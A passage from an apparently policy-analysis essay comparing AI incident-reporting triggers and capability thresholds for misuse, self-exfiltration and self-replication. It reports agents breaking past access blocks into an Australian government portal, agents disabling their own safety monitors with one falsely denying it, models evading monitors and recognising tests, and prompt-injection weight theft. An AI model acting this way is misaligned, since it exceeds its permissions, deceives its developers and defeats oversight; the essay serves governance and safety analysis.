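| Unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of model weights | Always counts | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always counts |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Always counts | Always counts | Always counts |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always counts |
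| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Always counts | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Commerce |

Under the enacted California text, a loss of control that breaks one person's arm must be reported. Property damage counts only under the catastrophic-risk definition, which requires more than $1 billion in damage, so a loss of control that destroyed $900 million worth of data and injured nobody would not have to be reported. The July draft would have required a report for the lost data.

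The injury condition also weakens California's rule for emergencies. A developer has 24 hours to report a critical safety incident that poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* presents this deadline as part of an early-warning system. But a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury. If an agent is outside its developer's control in a hospital's network but has not yet hurt a patient, the 24-hour rule does not apply unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the law specifies, or the case meets one of the other definitions. The FRONTIER Act's similar 24-hour rule works as intended because a loss of control counts even before anyone is hurt.

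A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if it injures no one. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's alert, quotes the requirement that the deception subvert controls or monitoring in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's act has the same qualifier. A developer can observe the deception directly, but must judge what the model might do on another occasion to decide whether the deception shows an increase in catastrophic risk.

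The FRONTIER Act's entry on loss of control reads, in full, "Loss of control of such model". The bill defines neither "loss" nor "control", so a court would have to supply the limits that the injury condition supplies in California. One limit might come from the bill's separate entry on deception, which covers deceptive subversion of monitoring and requires materially increased risk. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant, and this entry would be redundant if every subversion of monitoring were already a loss of control. A developer could therefore argue that a disabled monitor is not, by itself, a loss of control.

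The EU code has no reporting trigger for loss of control, even though it defines the term. Its deadlines depend on what the model led to, directly or indirectly:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's weights by the model itself;
- 10 days for a death;
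- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

A breach must be reported sooner than a death, so the order of the deadlines reflects how fast the authorities may need to act, not how bad the outcome is. The five-day rule also covers self-exfiltration that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas California requires a report only if it causes death or bodily injury. The code defines a "near miss" as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses need no report of their own, but they are included as background data when a serious incident does occur.

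### Two incidents from 2026

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past repeated access blocks and into non-public parts of the scheme's statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. Australian officials said it accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. They found no sign it had reached personal Medicare information. The government called the event a hack, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

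OpenAI learned of the breach only in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that collects the official statements and press reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

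On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine coding work. The fullest account is an AFP story in The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had been instructed not to send messages on the company's chat app. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off.

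OpenAI said that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for why this happened. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may have had some tendency to evade monitoring.

| Rule | Medicare breach | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | No. Nobody was hurt, and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and the increase in catastrophic risk is open to dispute |
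| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Only if the costs of the breach are damage to rights in money or property | Yes for the agent that denied it, doubtful for the other |
| FRONTIER Act | Arguably, as a loss of control | Arguably, as a loss of control |
| EU code | Probably, if the breach was "serious" | Probably not. A near miss at most |
| S. 2938 | Meets the definition, but the bill has no duty to report | Meets the definition, but the bill has no duty to report |

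The Medicare breach falls outside the enacted California text because the agent got around the controls of a foreign government's website, and the deception entry concerns only the developer's controls. It is harder to say whether OpenAI lost control of the agent in the ordinary sense. Nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing, so nobody tried to stop it, and a stop command might well have worked. A regulator applying the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether an unnoticed agent that could have been stopped was out of control, because the bill does not say. The better answer seems to be that it was, since people cannot reliably direct or correct a system whose actions they learn about two months later.

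That question doesn't arise under the EU code, because an agent's intrusion into a government's systems is a cybersecurity breach whoever was in control. It is still unclear whether the breach was serious enough, and whether a breach in Australia counts under rules that mainly concern the EU market.

The monitoring cases test the deception entry more directly. The Astra agent's false denial is about as clear an example of a model misleading its developer as anyone could expect outside a laboratory. Even so, a lawyer could point out that the agent made the denial after removing the monitor, so it did not use deception to remove it. The reply would be that the denial served to keep the monitor off. Under the July draft, that reply would probably have been enough.

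The enacted text also requires that the event demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, which depends on why the agent acted as it did. If the agent merely copied code too literally and then gave a wrong answer about it, OpenAI could say that the event demonstrated little more than carelessness. If the agent tended to evade monitoring, the risk is plainly higher. The developer has 15 days to report, and two weeks after the second case OpenAI still could not say which explanation was right. The duty to report therefore depends on a fact that the developer may not know by the deadline.

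### How wide a trigger should be

Advocates of wide triggers want governments to hear about problems while there is still time to act. The AI Safety Newsletter, which supported SB 53, argues that officials need to learn of incidents such as the loss of control of an agent "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". A trigger that requires injury serves that aim badly, because whether a disabled monitor leads to an injury depends largely on what the agent is working on at the time, and the lesson for safety is the same either way. Harmless cases also give a developer the best real-world evidence when it must judge whether a serious escape is foreseeable.

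Without a legal duty to report, the developer chooses what to disclose and when. In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were behind an incident on a German wiki. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew of it weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither of the EU code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

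OpenAI published its voluntary standard on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases, and comes with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. The company also began a new process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). The October disclosure shows that voluntary reporting can go well beyond the law, since the public learned within weeks about events that California's act probably does not cover. But a company can change a voluntary policy at any time, and its competitors need not have one.

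One argument for narrow triggers is that broad ones could produce too many reports. Large developers run enormous numbers of agents, and automated monitors watch many of them. OpenAI's customer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* warns that such a monitor can flag legitimate activity, and that a flag does not establish that an agent acted contrary to instructions. If each flag required a report, the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, would spend its time on false alarms. Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf". If officials keep hearing of losses of control that turn out to be trivial, they may come to regard the whole threat as speculative.

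Broad reporting triggers could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Deadlines run from discovery, so a company that searches its old logs takes on duties that a less careful company avoids. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a search. Under the FRONTIER Act, a late report could cost up to $1 million for each day of delay, which gives companies a reason to report quickly but also to avoid searching old logs.

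These objections are strong against a definition like the one in S. 2938, but weaker against the FRONTIER Act. That bill's 72-hour period begins only when a developer learns facts sufficient for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and an unreviewed flag would rarely be enough. There is also little evidence so far that the number of reports would be overwhelming. OpenAI's first six reports covered six months, though the company chose which cases to publish and a legal duty would surely produce more.

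A law can also filter out trivial cases by listing the kinds of failure that must be reported, rather than by requiring injury. American aviation rules, for example, require operators to notify investigators immediately of a flight-control failure, even if no one is hurt. The EU code similarly names self-exfiltration. A list for AI agents could include disabling a monitor, breaking into an outside system and moving model weights without permission. It would cover both of the 2026 incidents and exclude the chatbot that writes too many words. But it would cover only the failures its drafters thought of, and few drafters would have anticipated the incident involving the German wiki.

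California has a second reporting requirement that might cover some harmless cases. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The monitoring failures happened in internal use, so they could appear in these summaries. But a summary of assessments is not an incident report, and the developer decides whether a particular failure affected its assessment.

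None of these rules would necessarily have helped Australia. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to send a confidential report to the US Department of Commerce within three days of establishing the facts, perhaps as early as August. California's reports go to a state office and the EU's go to European authorities. None of the triggers compared here requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its model broke into. Australia's handling was also slow. According to Bot Mutiny's timeline, officials read OpenAI's email on 11 September, alerted the country's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

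## What the human attacker contributes to a misuse threshold

Reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong, whereas capability thresholds help a developer decide beforehand which safeguards a model needs. Most of these thresholds involve a person who misuses the model (the attacker), which gives testers something to measure. Without an attacker, a developer has to find evidence elsewhere.

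### Two descriptions of an attacker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures uplift against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

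OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The High level was still in use that November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that both new models had reached that level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, has a similar threshold for people with "basic technical backgrounds". Its threshold for novel weapons involves a much stronger attacker. A model reaches that threshold if a "well-resourced team" could use it to design and deploy a new weapon when the team would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and "otherwise" can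 mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (a threat model is a specific way a model could lead to harm).

| | OpenAI, High level | Anthropic, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Terrorism by non-state actors | No mention, beyond the term "threat actors" |
| Skill | A basic technical background | Recent PhDs from top programs |
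| Resources | No mention | Millions of dollars, for example |
| Target | No mention, but severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No mention, but the harm is comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | The best AI models of 2023, for example |

Both companies specify the size of the harm rather than a target. They also write little about motive, because anyone who sets out to build such a weapon has already shown their motive.

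Specifying the attacker's skill and the baseline tools makes the threshold testable. Researchers can recruit people with science degrees, give the model to some of them and only older tools to the rest, and compare the results. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the evaluation group METR. The wording of a threshold can still be ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, objects that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the relevant background, the number of capable attackers could be anywhere from 100 to a million.

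Other companies described attackers similarly in the policies that METR compared in December 2025. Google DeepMind's threshold concerned "low to medium resourced actors", and Meta's lowest threshold concerned small cells with low or moderate skill. Microsoft matched the attacker's skill to the difficulty of the weapon, rating a model "high" if it helped an expert with a novel weapon or a science graduate with a known one.

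The more a model can do by itself, the less the attacker has to contribute. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology if, once someone has connected it to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a pathogen "without human intervention". It can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI released its first model at the Critical cyber level in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that with the right tools and access the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Someone who attacks with such a model contributes access and the wish to attack, and perhaps little else.

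### A formula for misuse

Several research teams have turned descriptions like these into numerical risk estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that the steps of an attack succeed, and the harm from a successful attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure. Experts first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimate how much a model with certain test scores would change each factor, and a simulation combines their estimates into a range for the total risk.

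A simplified version of the formula is:

added harm per year = N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of people who fit the description of the attacker, and a is the chance that each of them makes an attempt in a given year. The chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, so the uplift is p₁ − p₀. H is the average harm from a successful attack.

All the numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 people fit the description and 1% of them try each year, which makes 10 attempts. The model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 500 people on average. The model then adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years, and 100 expected deaths a year.

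This version assumes that the model changes only the chance of success, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls efficacy uplift. A model may also cause more attacks (volume uplift) or let attackers reach larger and better-defended victims (target uplift). If the model also doubled the number of attempts, attackers would succeed 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 times a year, compared with 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 without the model. The added harm would be 250 expected deaths a year, two and a half times the first estimate.

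Safeguards fit into the same calculation. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes the chance of success depend on how much time an attacker spends. If a model would save an attacker 50 hours of work but getting past its safeguards takes 60, the attacker does better without it, so the model provides no uplift. A developer can therefore lower the risk without making its safeguards unbreakable, because people have limited time and patience.

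### The same formula without an attacker

For a model that escapes by itself, the corresponding formula is:

catastrophes per year = M × q × s × h

M is the number of model runs in a year, where a run is one task that one copy of the model carries out. For each run, q is the chance that the model acts against its developer, s is the chance that nobody stops the act in time, and h is the chance that an unstopped act causes harm above the legal threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

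Suppose a developer runs its model 10 million times a year, and the model acts against the developer in one run out of 100,000, or 100 times a year. Monitoring stops 99 of those acts. If one unstopped act in 1,000 crosses the legal threshold, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years.

The second formula is simpler because it has no uplift term. The risk of a model escaping is zero if the model does not exist, so no one has to estimate what would have happened with the tools of 2021. M is also easier to find than N, because a developer can count runs on its own servers, but nobody has a list of would-be bioterrorists.

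The other terms, especially q, are harder to estimate. The same calculation would give one catastrophe every ten years if the model acted against its developer in one run out of 1,000, and one every 100,000 years if it did so in one run out of 10 million. The result would be useless to a developer that could not tell these rates apart.

### Which terms lose their evidence

Estimates for misuse are also uncertain, but they can start from a historical record. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. It had money and trained scientists, but the attempts killed nobody. Experts can learn something about p₀ for a well-funded team from this, although it is only one case. Intelligence agencies can add to the record by watching who recruits microbiologists or buys unusual equipment. The motives behind terrorism also change slowly enough for a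 case from the 1990s to remain informative.

A model leaves no comparable trail before it acts, and its developer may not know what tendencies its training has produced. The breaches of 2026 have begun to provide a record, but mostly of models that newer ones have since replaced. Each new version is trained again, which can remove an old tendency or introduce another. Developers test how willing a model is to act, but OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

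The formula also treats runs as independent, but copies of a model share the same weights, so a tendency in one copy is probably present in all of them. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 model versions never act against their developer, and the remaining one does so in one run out of 100. The average rate is still one in 100,000, but a developer that trained the bad version would face 100,000 such acts in a year instead of 100.

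That many acts would also affect the other terms. Staff who can stop 99 acts out of 100 might stop only half of 100,000. With h still at one in 1,000, the 50,000 unstopped acts would lead to about 50 catastrophes in that year. The average over good and bad versions would be 0.05 a year, fifty times the figure for independent runs. The copies' actions could also combine, so that thefts or outages too small to meet the legal threshold separately would meet it together.

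For the same reason, a long period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. All the copies of a model might respond to the same trigger, such as a sign that nobody is monitoring them. If that trigger has not yet occurred, ten million uneventful runs are much weaker evidence than ten million independent trials would be.

There is more evidence for s, since a developer can stage escapes and count how many its monitors catch. Such a test only helps if the monitors are on. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The chance that OpenAI's own monitoring would miss the breach was therefore 100%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, names the breach as one of two developments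 that showed growing risks. The company's new monitoring checks the model's internal activity at every token, the short pieces of text a model processes one at a time. According to Constantin, it is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs.

Even a well-measured s may be too low for the cases that matter, because s depends on q. A model that tends to evade control might act mainly when it is unlikely to be caught. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, which gives some reason for concern.

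There is almost no data on the last term, h. No known escape has met the legal threshold, so experts have to reason from what a model could access. An agent that can move money or change hospital records could do more damage than one that can only edit a text file.

### The model as an insider

Someone could reply that the model is the attacker in the second formula. Companies already defend against employees who turn on them, and they could treat a model as another insider. Anthropic partly takes this approach, with plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

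The analogy between a hostile employee and a misaligned model holds well for access and opportunity. Both have legitimate work that gives them cover, and both may know something about the company's defenses. Anthropic recommends similar precautions against each, such as dividing systems into compartments and monitoring what happens inside them. For the most capable models, it thinks the controls on staff should probably extend to the chief executive. These precautions work whatever the insider's motive. The comparison does not require malice, since security teams usually count careless employees as insider threats too. It therefore fits the two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October, whether they were evasive or merely overzealous.

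Treating the model as the attacker also supplies most of what a misuse threshold describes, including the attacker's skill, resources and target. Tests can establish the model's skill. Its resources are its permissions and computing budget, and its target is the developer's control. Only the baseline is hard to define, because uplift compares an attacker with and without the model, and here the model is the attacker. A developer could instead compare the model with and without a particular permission. If an agent can do no damage outside a test machine but could shut down a customer's network once it has the passwords to the company's cloud account, the passwords raise the risk. This would be a practical way to set a threshold, because the developer decides who gets the passwords.

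The analogy fails on motive. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory who had authorized access to the bacteria, though some experts still doubt it. The investigators could draw on his emails, his psychiatric history and a pattern of late nights in the laboratory. An employer can likewise look for debts, grievances or contact with a foreign government before giving someone access, but none of these signs exists for a model.

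Researchers can run a model thousands of times in the same situation and see what it does, which no employer can do with a job applicant. But the results are informative only if the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, and it may not if it can recognize a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

Deterrence may not carry over to models either. An employee who sabotages a company risks prison and the loss of a career, which probably deters many people, but nobody knows what, if anything, would deter a model.

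The insider analogy also breaks down when copies of the same model check each other's work. Banks and weapons laboratories often require two people to approve a dangerous step, on the theory that two employees are unlikely to be corrupt in the same way at the same time. If one copy of a model writes a piece of code and another copy approves it, the two may share the same flaw, in which case the second approval adds little. OpenAI lists "colluding with oversight models" among the ways a model could undermine its safeguards. A company that adopts the insider analogy would therefore do better to use a human or a quite different model as the second approver.

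### Cases with both a hostile person and an uncontrolled model

Some cases involve both a human misuser and a loss of control. Asking whose motive explains each step makes these cases easier to classify.

A person might deliberately release an agent that nobody can control. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The agent only searched the web and posted on Twitter, but the episode showed that at least one person was willing to give such an instruction. The instruction removes the hardest term from the second formula, the model's own tendency to evade control. The model then only has to be able to evade control and likely to obey, and testers can check both by giving the order themselves.

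However, the person's motive may explain only the release. Someone who believes that AI systems should be free might set an agent loose without wanting anybody to die. If the agent later cuts off a city's water supply, that follows from how it pursues its goals, and we would not have predicted it by studying the person. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the release but poor for the harm that follows.

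Both companies use wording that applies regardless of motive. OpenAI's research category for self-replication covers models that act "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems covers those that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences if something directed them toward it, "either deliberately or inadvertently". This makes sense for a capability threshold, since the ability is the same in either case, but less sense for choosing safeguards. Refusing a request or closing an account can stop a customer who orders an agent to escape, but neither stops an agent that escapes during its developer's own tests.

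A spy who steals a model's weights has a motive for the theft, but probably not for anything the model does afterwards. A government that stole a model would presumably want it to be as obedient as its original developer wanted it to be. Anthropic deals with theft mainly in its misuse thresholds, where it recommends protection even against well-resourced thieves. The recommended protection is roughly at the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. This approach is reasonable for the theft itself.

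The stolen model could still escape from the thief, a case the state laws leave partly unsettled. The developer could no longer count or monitor the runs. The thief might not monitor them either, which would raise s toward 100%. If the thief also retrained the model to remove its refusals, the effect on q would be unknown.

A spy could also trick an agent into handing over the weights. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of such attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. At the latter rate, an attacker who could make 500 independent attempts would still have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. Testers can estimate this risk fairly well because they can try the spy's tricks themselves and count how often they work.

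This last case belongs with misuse because the spy's motive explains the whole event. To an observer, it would look just like self-exfiltration, with an agent sending its own weights to an unknown server. An investigator might have to read everything the agent had read before it acted to tell which had happened.

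## Thresholds for autonomy, self-exfiltration and self-replication

Testing beforehand whether a model can send its own weights to an unknown server is easier than working out afterwards why it did. Developers have set thresholds for this ability and for two others that bear on the evasion clause: working for a long time without help, and keeping copies of itself running. Between 2023 and 2025, several developers dropped these thresholds or made them non-binding, while models became much better at the tasks involved.

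### Working alone, getting out and staying alive

Autonomy is the ability to pursue long tasks without human help. For example, a company might give an agent a day to move the company's accounts to new software, leaving the agent to plan the work and fix its own errors. However capable the agent is, the company has not lost control of it, because an engineer checks on it every few hours and can stop it at any time.

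A model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights, the numbers that training produces, out of its developer's systems without permission. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but the copy does nothing until it is run.

Copying a model's weights may need little autonomy, since an agent that already has access to the file might need only one command. Access and bandwidth matter more. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Transferring that would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the developer time to notice.

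Self-replication means that a model sets up copies of itself and keeps them running. To do this on rented computers, it has to open an account with a provider, transfer its weights, pay the bills and restart copies that crash. This takes far more autonomy than copying a file, because the work continues for as long as the copies run.

A model can replicate without exfiltrating anything. For example, an open-weight model can download a copy of itself from a public website. Businesses also routinely let software start extra copies of a program when traffic rises, and an agent that does this with permission has not escaped or evaded anyone. An agent might also open fifty more sessions of itself through its developer's paid service, but these would all run on the developer's servers and stop when the developer closed the account.

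The definitions in OpenAI's 2025 framework are narrower than these. "Long-range autonomy" means carrying out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause one of the framework's serious harms, such as a major cyberattack. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. A model that quietly did freelance work to pay for its servers would not qualify, because its actions would fall far short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

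The replication category also excludes models that rely on abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. For example, a model that obtained computers by hacking into them would fall under cybersecurity. The replication category therefore mainly covers models that sustain themselves by renting computers, persuading people or committing fraud.

### How OpenAI's binding levels became research categories

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI (2023) made "model autonomy" one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and persuasion. It had four levels.

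| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by starting a cloud server, or do well-specified coding tasks on a small practice codebase |
| High | Do open-ended, new machine-learning work on a production codebase that would be a significant step toward self-improvement |
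| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" with minimal instruction, or self-exfiltrate under current security, or do AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. This committed OpenAI to stop developing a model that could still copy itself out of the company's systems after all the precautions.

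The company reasoned that a model that could replicate or self-exfiltrate would be very difficult to control and might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down. Although this was the clearest early threshold for loss of control, the company began its description of the category with human misuse, explaining that autonomy "enables actors to run scaled misuse" that adapts and resists shutdown.

The self-exfiltration test was unusual because it depended on "current prevailing security" as well as on the model. The same model could be at the Critical level in a company with weak security and below it in a company with strong security. This makes models harder to compare, but it is appropriate because a model's ability to escape depends partly on the developer's defenses.

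In April 2025 OpenAI split the category. Automated AI research became a tracked category with binding levels, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes research categories as areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Self-exfiltration no longer appears by name in either list.

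OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it demoted autonomy and replication because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", but it did not specify which criteria they failed.

Severity and irreversibility seem unlikely to have been the problem, at least for replication, since a model with copies on hundreds of rented servers would be very hard to recall. Measurability is a likelier obstacle, because a developer can test whether a model is able to rent a server much more easily than whether a replicating model would go on to kill thousands of people. Autonomy also fits the framework's general explanation of research categories, which is that some capabilities cause no harm directly but could undermine the safeguards against other risks.

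Demotion to a research category means that OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve its measurements and share summaries where feasible. OpenAI still has a conditional duty tied to long-range autonomy, which is to report on safeguards against misalignment for models that are dangerous in other ways, but it and its critics disagree about when that duty applies. For replication, the only response listed is to make it a tracked category, and the framework sets no test score or date for doing so.

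Constantin reported that OpenAI rewrote the framework in August 2026 because the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. By then the binding rules on replication and self-exfiltration from 2023 had been gone for over a year.

OpenAI has added precautions that would make self-exfiltration harder. After the Hugging Face breach, it began isolating its research systems so that one compromised service should not be enough to give a model access to the internet. It monitors for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

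The monitoring is compulsory when models "of Sol capability or higher" use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Basing this requirement on general ability makes sense if a capable model might find a way out that no specific test anticipated. However, outsiders cannot easily check whether the precautions are strong enough, because OpenAI has not published a level of exfiltration ability that the precautions are supposed to withstand.

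OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for California's law and the EU code, again covers some of the same abilities, in three tiers for loss of control. At the highest tier, a model outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This comes close to self-replication, though the tiers do not mention a model copying its weights. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement.

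### What other developers did

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold that matched self-replication almost exactly. A model would reach it if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company removed this threshold in February 2025 and added others for deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developer's goals.

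Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication in laboratory tests as grounds for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it replaced that threshold with a checkpoint, a model's ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing, but not automatically to stronger safeguards.

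By December 2025, only a minority of AI companies' safety policies still listed replication as a threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies most often listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Magic, a small developer of coding models, listed autonomous replication, while Naver and xAI listed loss of control in general.

Microsoft's policy in the same comparison tracked "advanced autonomy", including AI research, and rated models from low to critical. Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It set thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" particular attacks, so a model that escaped by itself would not seem to reach any of Meta's thresholds.

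| Developer | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Binding levels for autonomy, self-exfiltration and replication (2023) | Autonomy and replication are research categories, and self-exfiltration has no entry (2025 version, in use in September 2026) |
| Anthropic | Threshold for early signs of replication (2023) | Threshold for misaligned systems capable of catastrophic sabotage (July 2026) |
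| Google DeepMind | Threshold for replication on rented hardware (2024) | Thresholds for misalignment (December 2025) |
| Microsoft | | Four levels of advanced autonomy (December 2025) |
| Meta | | No threshold for any of these abilities (December 2025) |

The main danger of replication is that the developer can no longer intervene. A model that is harmless on the day it escapes might later learn new skills or obtain better tools, and no safety team would be there to test it again. This is a reason to give replication its own threshold. The argument against a separate threshold is that a model that keeps copies of itself running harms people only by doing something else, such as attacking a power grid, and developers already have thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons. But relying on those thresholds assumes that the developer can still intervene when the model reaches one of them.

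### METR's time horizons

Autonomy is by far the best measured of the three abilities. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the main measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

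p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would make horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year.

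METR needed the harder tasks because its January task set, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), already contained relatively few that the newest models failed. In May, METR warned that any time horizon above 16 hours measured with that set was unreliable.

The measure describes the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time that an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

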